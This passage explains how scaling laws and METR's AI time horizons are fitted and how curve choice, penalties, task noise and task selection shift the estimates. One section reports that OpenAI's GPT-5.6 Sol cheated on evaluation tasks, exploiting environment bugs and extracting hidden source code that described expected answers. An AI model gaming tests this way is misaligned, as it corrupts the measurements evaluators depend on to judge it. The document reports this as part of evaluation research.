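For the real ladders, the certificates cover the minimum fitting loss but not the bands, which came from the local search. The standard fits were within 10⁻⁵ of the minimum in absolute terms, and proving the edges of a five-parameter envelope at that tolerance would have taken more compute than was available.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of parameters, d. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows as (1/ε)^d, where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies the work by 8 for a three-parameter law and by 32 for a five-parameter one. In practice, the algorithm discards most boxes early, and finding a certified best fit is feasible for both kinds of law.

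Mapping the near-optimal set takes more computation, because the algorithm has to trace its whole boundary. Mlodozeniec and Frei drew a long, curved region for an artificial law using a tolerance of roughly 90 times the minimum loss. The region shows the shape of the trade-off between the parameters but greatly exaggerates its extent.

The analysis also takes the observed losses as given, though each comes from a single training run. Repeating a run with a different random initialisation or data order would give a slightly different loss, which could move both the best fit and the envelope. Mlodozeniec and Frei leave this for future work.

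### What a tolerance of 1% means

The statistical meaning of a tolerance of 1% of the minimum loss depends on the number of runs, so the tolerance is not a confidence level. Over most of its range, the Huber loss grows in proportion to the gap between prediction and observation, which corresponds to noise with a double-exponential distribution. Suppose the runs are independent, the formula is right, and the analyst estimates the size of the noise separately for each fit. The data are then about 1.01^N times less probable under a fit with a loss 1% above the minimum than under the best fit, where N is the number of runs.

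With 10 runs, a fit whose error is 1% above the minimum makes the data only 1.1 times less probable, which is no real evidence against that fit. A fit 20% above the minimum would make the data only about six times less probable. A 1% envelope therefore leaves out many curves that the data cannot exclude. With the 149 runs of the DCLM ladder, a 1% tolerance corresponds to a factor of 4.4, which is closer to a usual statistical cut-off.

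The same calculation applies to the real ladders, which all have at least 81 runs. A fit 180% above the minimum makes 81 observations about 10³⁶ times less probable than the best fit, or 10¹⁸ times with bell-shaped noise. The data rule out such a fit, so the width of that ladder's band mostly reflects the optimiser. At 2% above the minimum, the factor is between 5 and 19, depending on the ladder, so a band at that threshold is much closer to a true range of uncertainty.

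Even with a sensible tolerance, an envelope gives only the extremes and does not show which forecasts inside it are more likely. It also describes only the curve, while actual training runs would scatter around it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this point about bootstrap intervals, which measure the spread of the fitted curve and so understate the uncertainty about a new run. It instead uses conformal prediction, in which an analyst holds back the largest runs, fits the curve to the others, and uses the prediction errors on the held-back runs to set the width of the forecast band.

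This method would catch some errors in the formula as well as noise. But it assumes that the new run resembles the held-back ones, which is hard to defend at 300 times the training range. The fit also depends on which runs are included. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that its fitted parameters depended on the range of data in nearly all cases, and its confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

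### Better optimisers

When a wide band comes from poor optimisation, some remedies take less computation than branch and bound. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, describe scaling-law fits as fragile, partly because the fitting loss is nearly flat around its minimum, which is also why the Chinchilla search failed. They tried two search methods that were more thorough.

Basin-hopping runs a local optimiser such as L-BFGS until it settles, makes a random jump, and runs it again. Videau and colleagues used 2,000 restarts and calculated slopes exactly instead of estimating them numerically. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, uses no slopes. It samples candidate parameter values, then shifts and reshapes the sampling distribution towards the better ones. Both methods reached equally good fits, but only L-BFGS needed careful tuning. Agreement between two such different methods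 is good evidence, but not proof, that no better fit remains to be found. Each method also returns only one fit, with no information about other parameter values that fit about as well.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the fitting problem with a technique called variable projection. If α and β are fixed, then N^(−α) and D^(−β) are known for every run, and ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B exactly. The optimiser then searches over only the two exponents, which allows a denser grid of starting points. A budget of 1,024 starting points covers 32 values of each exponent, compared with four values of each parameter in a five-parameter search.

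Variable projection also removes most of the flatness in the fitting loss. Because of that flatness, a step that improves the exponents can satisfy the stopping rule while A and B are still far from their best values. In one noise-free example, the loss curved 3.5 × 10¹¹ times as much in its steepest direction as in its flattest. Variable projection reduced that ratio to about 11.

Czech and colleagues then ran 9,216 noisy fits with each of several methods, on data with very unequal exponents and badly centred samples. The table gives the largest error in the exponent *a*, which determines how the best model size grows with compute.

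| Method | Largest error in *a* |
|---|---|
| Variable projection | 34% |
| Chinchilla-style fit from a grid of starting points | 44% |
| Direct fit from one random starting point | 296% |
| Parabola fits | 716% |

Variable projection works with squared errors in the loss itself, not with the log-scale Huber loss that most analysts use. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that the log-scale version forecasts better in their experience, but call this evidence anecdotal. The choice of error measure changes the fit even when the optimiser is perfect. On 217 reconstructed Chinchilla runs, Czech and colleagues obtained a loss floor of 1.905 with squared errors and 1.827 with a Huber loss. The set of near-optimal fits under either measure does not account for this difference.

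Variable projection finds the best fit more reliably, but it doesn't narrow the range of parameter values that fit almost as well. The grid over the two exponents could still help show how wide that range is. Czech and colleagues use the grid only to find the best fit, but an analyst could also keep every pair of exponents with a loss near the minimum. Those pairs would roughly map the near-optimal set for squared errors.

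### A stable method with a biased answer

Some laboratories avoid the five-parameter fit. DeepMind's fixed-budget method fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and takes the model size at its lowest point as the best for that budget. A line through these lowest points then gives the best size at larger budgets. Each step has a single solution that a computer finds directly, so the fit can't get stuck in a local optimum or stop before the search is finished.

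Czech and colleagues showed that fitting a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size can give the wrong optimum even with noise-free data from the published Chinchilla law. The true curve is steeper on one side whenever the exponents α and β differ, but a parabola is symmetric, so its lowest point is slightly off. With model sizes from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum, the forecast of the optimal number of tokens at 10²⁴ FLOP was 5.1% too low. When one exponent was three times the other, it was 23% too low. More runs of the same kind would not reduce the error, because it comes from the parabola's shape.

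Samples that are not centred on the optimum add a further error, and if the offset changes with the budget, it distorts the exponent too. On Meta's published Llama 3 data, the optimal token count from the parabolas was about 60% higher than from a direct fit of the five-parameter law. If the direct fit is correct, using the higher count at the compute budget of Meta's largest Llama 3 model would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). Most of the disagreement vanished when Czech and colleagues removed off-centre runs and budgets at which the losses barely curved, which suggests poor sampling caused it.

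### Changing the formula

All of these methods take the formula as given. Videau and colleagues changed it by adding one parameter, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law, in which the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much text it is trained on. Other values of k let model size and the amount of text interact. On Meta's grid of training runs, both formulas were accurate inside the range of the data, with average errors of 0.81% for the Chinchilla law and 0.33% for the new one. On three much larger runs, the errors were 5.17% and 0.70%, a striking gap but a small sample. On seven large runs from another collection, Farseer, the errors were almost equal, at 2.46% and 2.31%.

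The extra parameter creates a new ridge. With k below 1, the reducible loss falls more slowly at large scale, so the formula can reproduce a flattening curve with a lower floor. The fitted floor dropped from 1.75 to 1.14 on Meta's grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent. Videau and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the floor is almost zero.

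The two formulas also imply different compute-optimal ratios of training tokens to parameters. When both are fitted to Farseer and extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the optimal ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla law and between 20 and 40 under the new law. Estimates made directly from the slope of the measured losses, without either formula, support the lower range, though they also rely on extrapolation. The new law's optimal ratio rises with compute when the law is fitted to Meta's grid but falls when it is fitted to Farseer.

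Further training runs could help to distinguish between equally good fits, and they need not be the runs that use the most compute. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) chose runs by how useful they would be for a particular forecast. Their forecasts were often nearly as accurate as those from a full ladder of runs, with about 10% of its training budget.

On the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, the two formulas fit almost equally well, with average errors within the data of 0.63% for the Chinchilla law and 0.61% for the new one. The Chinchilla law does slightly better on the largest models and the new law on the longest training runs. Their floors are 1.91 and 1.85, respectively. A prediction envelope certified for one formula would still leave out forecasts from the other that these runs support equally well.

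## METR's time horizon for a single model: how the success curve changes the number

Scaling laws are fitted to measured losses, but each point on METR's chart of time horizons is itself the output of a fitted curve. METR gives an AI model a set of tasks, records its passes and failures, and fits a curve of the probability of success against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Fitting a different curve to the same results gives a different horizon, and in METR's own checks the horizon changed most for the most capable model.

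*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which measures how hard a task an AI model can do by how long the task takes people. It does not measure how long the AI model works. AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the results.

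### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and their lengths range from about a second to between 20 and 30 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those. The AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

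In March 2026 METR published a review of its own method, which gives the formula for the chance of success on a task of length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is the logistic curve, and it simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β.

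METR chooses the h and β that maximise a weighted log-likelihood,

Σ w·(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The sum for one AI model does not involve any other, so METR fits each separately.

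To get the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. Then (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, and

80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

Both horizons therefore come from the same two parameters. The two curves in the next table are invented. The first has h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. The second has h = 9 hours and β = 0.8, which gives an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes.

| Task length | Success, h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 | Success, h = 9 hours, β = 0.8 |
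|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 66% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 52% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 39% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 28% |

The first AI model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, while the second has a 50% horizon of 9 hours and a slope of 0.8. The first model's 50% horizon is therefore a third longer, but its 80% horizon is a quarter shorter. Yet the two success curves never differ by more than four percentage points on tasks of up to eight hours. Only longer tasks could separate them clearly, and the suite has few of those. The two pairs of values lie on a ridge, meaning a range of parameter combinations that fit the data about equally well, much like the floor and exponent of a scaling law.

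METR calculates its error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round resamples task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task. METR recalculates the weights each round, and the confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

Drawing whole families and tasks is necessary because repeated attempts at the same task give similar results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of attempts at one task, every attempt had the same outcome. If the attempts were independent, METR's curve would predict about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of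 eight tasks.

### A penalty that flattened the curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised ten times the log-likelihood minus β², so a steeper curve scored higher only if its better fit to the data outweighed the β² penalty. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep a parameter away from extreme values. This one pulled β towards zero, as a prior centred on a completely flat curve would have done. METR now describes that choice as not well motivated.

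The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong AI model, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, so the data mainly fix the curve to the left of the 50% point, as at four hours in the table above. A shallower curve through the same place reaches 50% at a longer task length, which raises the horizon. For a weak AI model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so the shallower curve lowers it. The 80% horizon generally fell for both.

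METR fixed the problem by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which made the penalty negligible. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Those of earlier models changed less, though some of their 80% horizons changed more. The error came from a single setting in the code, as it did with Chinchilla's optimiser. Such a small penalty could change a horizon by a fifth only because the long tasks constrained the slopes of the best AI models' success curves so loosely.

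### Failures on very easy tasks

Removing the penalty left some distortion in the slope. The logistic curve's predicted chance of success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, but AI models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and those failures sharply reduce the log-likelihood. If the curve gave a task a 99.9% chance of success, a failure reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure at even odds. A smaller β avoids such large reductions by lowering the predictions for short tasks, but it also flattens the rest of the curve.

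METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic that had the longest measured horizon in March 2026. METR changed the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. By the formula, β rose from about 0.6 to between 0.9 and 1.0.

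Opus 4.6's results on long tasks had not changed, so a quarter of its 50% horizon depended on a few failures on short tasks. No other AI model's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test. METR thinks Opus 4.6's did because it was the closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths, where few longer tasks constrain the curve.

### Other curves for the same results

METR then tried a range of alternatives, most of them meant to be less sensitive to such slips.

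| Alternative | How it differs from the standard fit |
|---|---|
| Common slope | All AI models share one β |
| Reliability ceiling | Predicted success never exceeds 99.5% |
| Beta-binomial | Has the same ceiling and allows attempts at one task to resemble each other |
| Cauchy curve | Approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull curve | Treats failure as a survival study treats death, with task length in place of age |
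| Least squares | Minimises squared gaps, so predictions near 0% or 100% matter less |
| Non-parametric methods | Impose no fixed formula and follow the local success rate |

For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon than the standard fit. For recent AI models, METR estimates that using a different method can lower the horizon by up to 35% or raise it by up to 100%.

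METR compared the curves by cross-validation across task families. For each AI model and family, it fitted the curve without that model's attempts at the family, then used the curve to predict the outcomes of those attempts. It held out whole families because tasks within a family can be very similar, which would make single held-out tasks too easy to predict. The logistic fit with a common slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits had higher errors that were close to one another.

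This suggests that a separate slope for each AI model adds more noise than information. With a common slope, METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, 30% below the standard estimate of 12 hours. However, the result is weaker evidence about Opus 4.6's horizon than it seems, because the errors are averaged over the whole suite, and a curve can predict well on average without being accurate at eight hours and beyond.

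Using the same slope for every AI model also makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, about a fifth on METR's figures. The 80% horizon then adds no information beyond the 50% horizon, which matters for the dispute over the 80% trend.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, repeated the comparison independently. The common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 scores. They then relaxed an assumption that both versions share, that difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Their formula for AI model j is

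log(p/(1 − p)) = α_j − β·f(log₂ t)

where α_j is the model's ability and f is a smooth rising curve that all AI models share. Stretching or shifting f and adjusting α and β to compensate would leave every prediction unchanged, so f is exactly non-identifiable until the analyst fixes its scale. Nguyen and Fithian did this by setting its values at the shortest and longest tasks. They also fitted a fuller version in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

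The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly harder for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR had also tried flexible curves, but they did no better than the common slope, probably because METR fitted a separate curve to each AI model.

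Both new versions predicted held-out families better than the common slope on all 12 scores. Much of the gain came from older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. So the choice of curve can matter even where the suite has plenty of longer tasks.

When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities α_j and plotted them instead of the horizons, the points almost matched those on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may measure general ability on the suite more accurately than it measures task length. This matters little for ranking AI models, but more for a reader who takes a horizon of "four minutes" literally.

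### Noise in the task lengths

All of these fits treat the length of each task as known. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are likely to include many overestimates, since overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be among them. This would inflate the 50% horizons of the best AI models.

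As a simple check, METR reduced every task length above 8 hours to 8 hours. Recent 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so extreme overestimates of a few long tasks cannot be the main reason the horizons are high. But a task recorded at 6 hours may really take 2, and the cap would not correct that.

METR's other method was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". An analyst can't remove the noise from the data, but can add more and use the effect to estimate the horizon without noise. METR first estimated how much noise the lengths already contain. It then made 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several levels λ, where λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of that estimate, and fitted the horizon for each copy. The ratio of the new horizon to the original roughly followed e^(cλ), and METR estimated c. Removing the original noise corresponds to λ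 = −1, so the corrected horizon is the original times e^(−c).

For Opus 4.6 under the standard fit, the correction is −36%, which implies that one extra dose raised the horizon by about 56% on average (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). The next table gives METR's corrected horizons for several curves. Dividing out METR's percentage corrections gives the approximate uncorrected values.

| Curve | Uncorrected 50% horizon | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
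|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Reliability ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Common slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The highest value is more than 40% above the lowest before the correction and about 15% above it afterwards. Noise in the task lengths may therefore cause part of the disagreement between curves. The common slope is much less sensitive to this noise.

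SIMEX itself extrapolates from a fitted curve, so it carries the risks of extrapolation. If the horizon rose in a straight line by 56% per dose, the correction would be −56%. The simulated results also varied widely, from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase with about one extra dose. METR concludes that noise might inflate the 50% horizons of the best AI models enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025, the correction made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons. The 80% horizons were consistently too low, perhaps by 20%.

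Even if every human attempt were timed perfectly, the estimated task lengths would depend on how the times are used. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise the average human time by about 25%, according to a January 2026 note for METR. METR also ignores failed human attempts. Treating a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours would raise the estimates further.

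### The choice of tasks

METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of its task suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of long research problems in machine learning. When METR excluded the public tasks, most AI models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

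RE-Bench caused almost all of the fall. The success rate on one of its tasks rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6, and on three others it rose from between 25% and 50% to at least 86%. METR's explanation, that a handful of tasks can move the result a long way, is more likely than Opus 4.6 having seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

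The bootstrap does cover this kind of uncertainty, so its intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note could not say whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

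METR notes that reasonable changes to the method generally leave the horizon inside these intervals. Each change to the Opus 4.6 estimate does so separately, but combining them can move the estimate below the interval. With only private tasks and a correction for noise, the four curves in the table give horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. The interval starts at about 5 hours 18 minutes, so two of these values are just below it and two are just inside. The bootstrap also uses the same formula in every round, so it cannot detect an error that the formula makes every time. Since most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon of recent AI models, the lower half of the interval deserves more weight than the bootstrap alone gives it.

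Critics have objected that the suite has too few tasks near the best AI models' horizons. The original version had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range those horizons passed through in 2025. One critic noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks of one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and the logistic curve had to fit both results. The critic suspected that there were only six tasks of two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests. A developer could also raise its model's horizon, deliberately or not, by training on the few kinds of task in the one-to-four-hour range.

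The same critic suspected that the logistic curve itself produced the steady growth across AI models. Two replies tested this. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in the logarithm of task length and still found exponential growth, though with huge error bars for some AI models. Another commentator estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall formula. His interval for each AI model included every length at which the data could not exclude a 50% success rate. These intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, and the overall trend was similar.

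The replies largely resolve the suspicion about the trend, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and a factor-of-two error is small on that scale. But they support the complaint about estimates for single AI models. The logistic curve has narrower intervals because it uses results on tasks far from the 50% point, including very short ones, to help locate that point. The experiment with Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks shows how those results can distort the estimate.

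### At the ceiling of the suite

If an AI model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to lower the fitted success curve at long task lengths. Some bootstrap rounds happen to omit most of the tasks the model failed, and the fitted horizon in those rounds becomes very long. This is how the interval for Opus 4.6 could reach 66 hours even though no task in the suite takes more than 30 hours.

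METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". On the same day it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. A lower bound is the right way to report such a result. Plotting it as an ordinary point at 16 hours will bias the trend downwards.

In the next case, the horizon depended on what counted as a success. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public AI model it had tested with its standard software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

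| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks from which METR would have learned the most. The estimates also differ far more than those from different success curves. The 71-hour estimate is outside the interval for the standard method, and the 11.3-hour estimate is outside the interval for discarding, so a reader who saw only one interval would not expect the other result.

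Each treatment has a bias. Counting cheating as failure, the standard method, clearly measures how often the AI model completed tasks within the rules. But it understates what the AI model can do if it could also have solved those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the AI model did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating is fair only if the AI model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, but an AI model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

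In early September 2026, Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to the tracker. Later that month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks to help assess whether it could greatly accelerate AI research. METR published a new round of results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

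According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated chart includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. METR needs longer tasks to put an upper limit on the best AI models' horizons. However, expert estimates of their lengths would be noisier than timed attempts. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship between length and difficulty could have another unusually flat or steep stretch over the new range, which checks that assume a straight line would miss.

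## The trend in time horizons: steady, accelerating or levelling off

METR forecasts AI progress by fitting a second curve to the results of the first. Once each AI model has a horizon h, METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out and fits a straight line through the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + b·d

Here d is the release date in years and b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 365/b days. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth in the horizon. Errors in individual horizons matter less here than which models the line is fitted to and whether the trend is straight.

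### How the doubling time depends on the window

METR (2026) published doubling times for three time windows when it introduced its current task suite in January. The table lists them in days, with 95% intervals where METR reported them. The last column converts the newer figures into growth per year.

| Models released | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth, newer suite |
|---|---|---|---|
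| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

These rates lead to very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the newer suite. From there, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in July 2028 at the slowest rate, September 2027 at the middle one and February 2027 at the fastest.

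The rates differ partly because horizons hardly grew during 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and an updated version had one of 3.6 minutes in November. Choosing the window amounts to choosing a breakpoint by eye, because a window that starts in 2023 includes this flat period and one that starts in 2024 leaves it out. The later window also has fewer models to average over.

The trend also depends on which tasks are used. Moving to the newer suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. When METR corrected its penalty on the slope in March, the trend changed much less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days after the correction.

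Cotra had to choose between these rates in January 2026, when she forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

The result for Opus 4.6 cannot by itself show which of the three rates is right. The model came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the three rates predict a time horizon of 6.9, 7.9 or 9.6 hours for it. The measured 12 hours is above all three predictions, but they all lie within its very wide 95% interval. The newsletter Understanding AI was right to leave open whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

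A speed-up could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, puts current growth at tenfold a year but forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, and that they can't expand it as quickly once it takes up a sizable share of their compute.

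### Four shapes fitted to the same results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, replaced METR's two steps with one Bayesian model. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty. The chance that AI model i succeeds at task j is

p = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

where σ is the logistic function, as before. The AI model's ability is θ_i and the task's difficulty is b_j. The discrimination a_j measures how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones. Two further equations connect these quantities to task length and release date:

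b_j = μ + κ·log t_j + ε_j

θ_i = f(d_i) + u_i

Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time t_j, but ε_j allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Ability follows a trend f over release dates, and u_i allows an AI model to be better or worse than others released on the same date. Because difficulty is linear in log time, a straight-line f again means that the horizon grows exponentially.

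The four models in the analysis differ only in the shape of f. The dates below are posterior means for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the debate over the AI Futures timelines model.

| Trend in ability | Parameters | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
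| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating (S-curve) | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate since 2023. Yet it reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, a year later than METR's rate gives for a working month. The likely reason is that the analysis counts a month as 730 hours, around the clock, rather than 167 working hours. Running the linear trend back from September 2028 gives a horizon of about 43 minutes in February 2025 if a month is 730 hours, and 10 minutes if it is 167. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a measured horizon of 60 minutes, which is closer to the first figure. Dates comparable with METR's would therefore be earlier, by about nine months for the linear trend.

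The analysis compared the shapes using leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each result from a fit to all the others and sums the log probabilities assigned to the actual results. The four totals differed by at most about 6 points, and the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was practically the same for every shape. A METR researcher pointed out that the fits left out models from before 2023 and guessed that the full history would favour a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law. Adding the older models reduced the largest difference in scores to about 3 points. All four smooth curves fitted poorly around a visible kink in the data near 2024.

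The near-tie is weak evidence that the four trends forecast equally well. Leave-one-out scoring normally removes one result at a time. If that result belongs to GPT-5, GPT-5's other results already determine its ability through u_i, and the trend over release dates adds almost nothing to the prediction. The trends would therefore score about equally, despite their very different extrapolations, even if one of them forecast new AI models much better than the others.

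Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight shapes to the logarithms of METR's horizons up to a cut-off date, predicted the horizons of AI models released later, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated this. The first cut-off was January 2024, and the main score was the error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI did the same for three other measures of capability.

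For METR's horizons and two of the other measures, a single straight line since 2023 did worse than shapes that allowed growth to speed up. The best predictor across the three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The test is good evidence that growth sped up between 2023 and early 2026, but it included no S-curve, so it does not test whether growth is about to slow.

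The Bayesian analysis has a similar gap. Its power law can bend up or down, and the fitted curve bends up. The author takes this as no support for slower-than-exponential growth, at least within that model. But a power law bends the same way throughout, so the speed-up in 2024 is enough to make it bend up. An S-curve, which can bend up and then down, fitted about as well.

The intervals in the table are also too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the model treats the human times as exact. Each interval is also calculated as if its trend shape were correct. The author did not test how sensitive the results are to the priors, a test that would matter for the distant dates.

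### Why the singularity date did not move

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Its posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior. A simple curve of this kind shows why:

log₂ h = a + c/(T − d)

where T is the date of the singularity. If T moves further away, a larger c and a different a can keep the level and the average slope over the data unchanged. Only the bend changes, and over a short window the bend is tiny.

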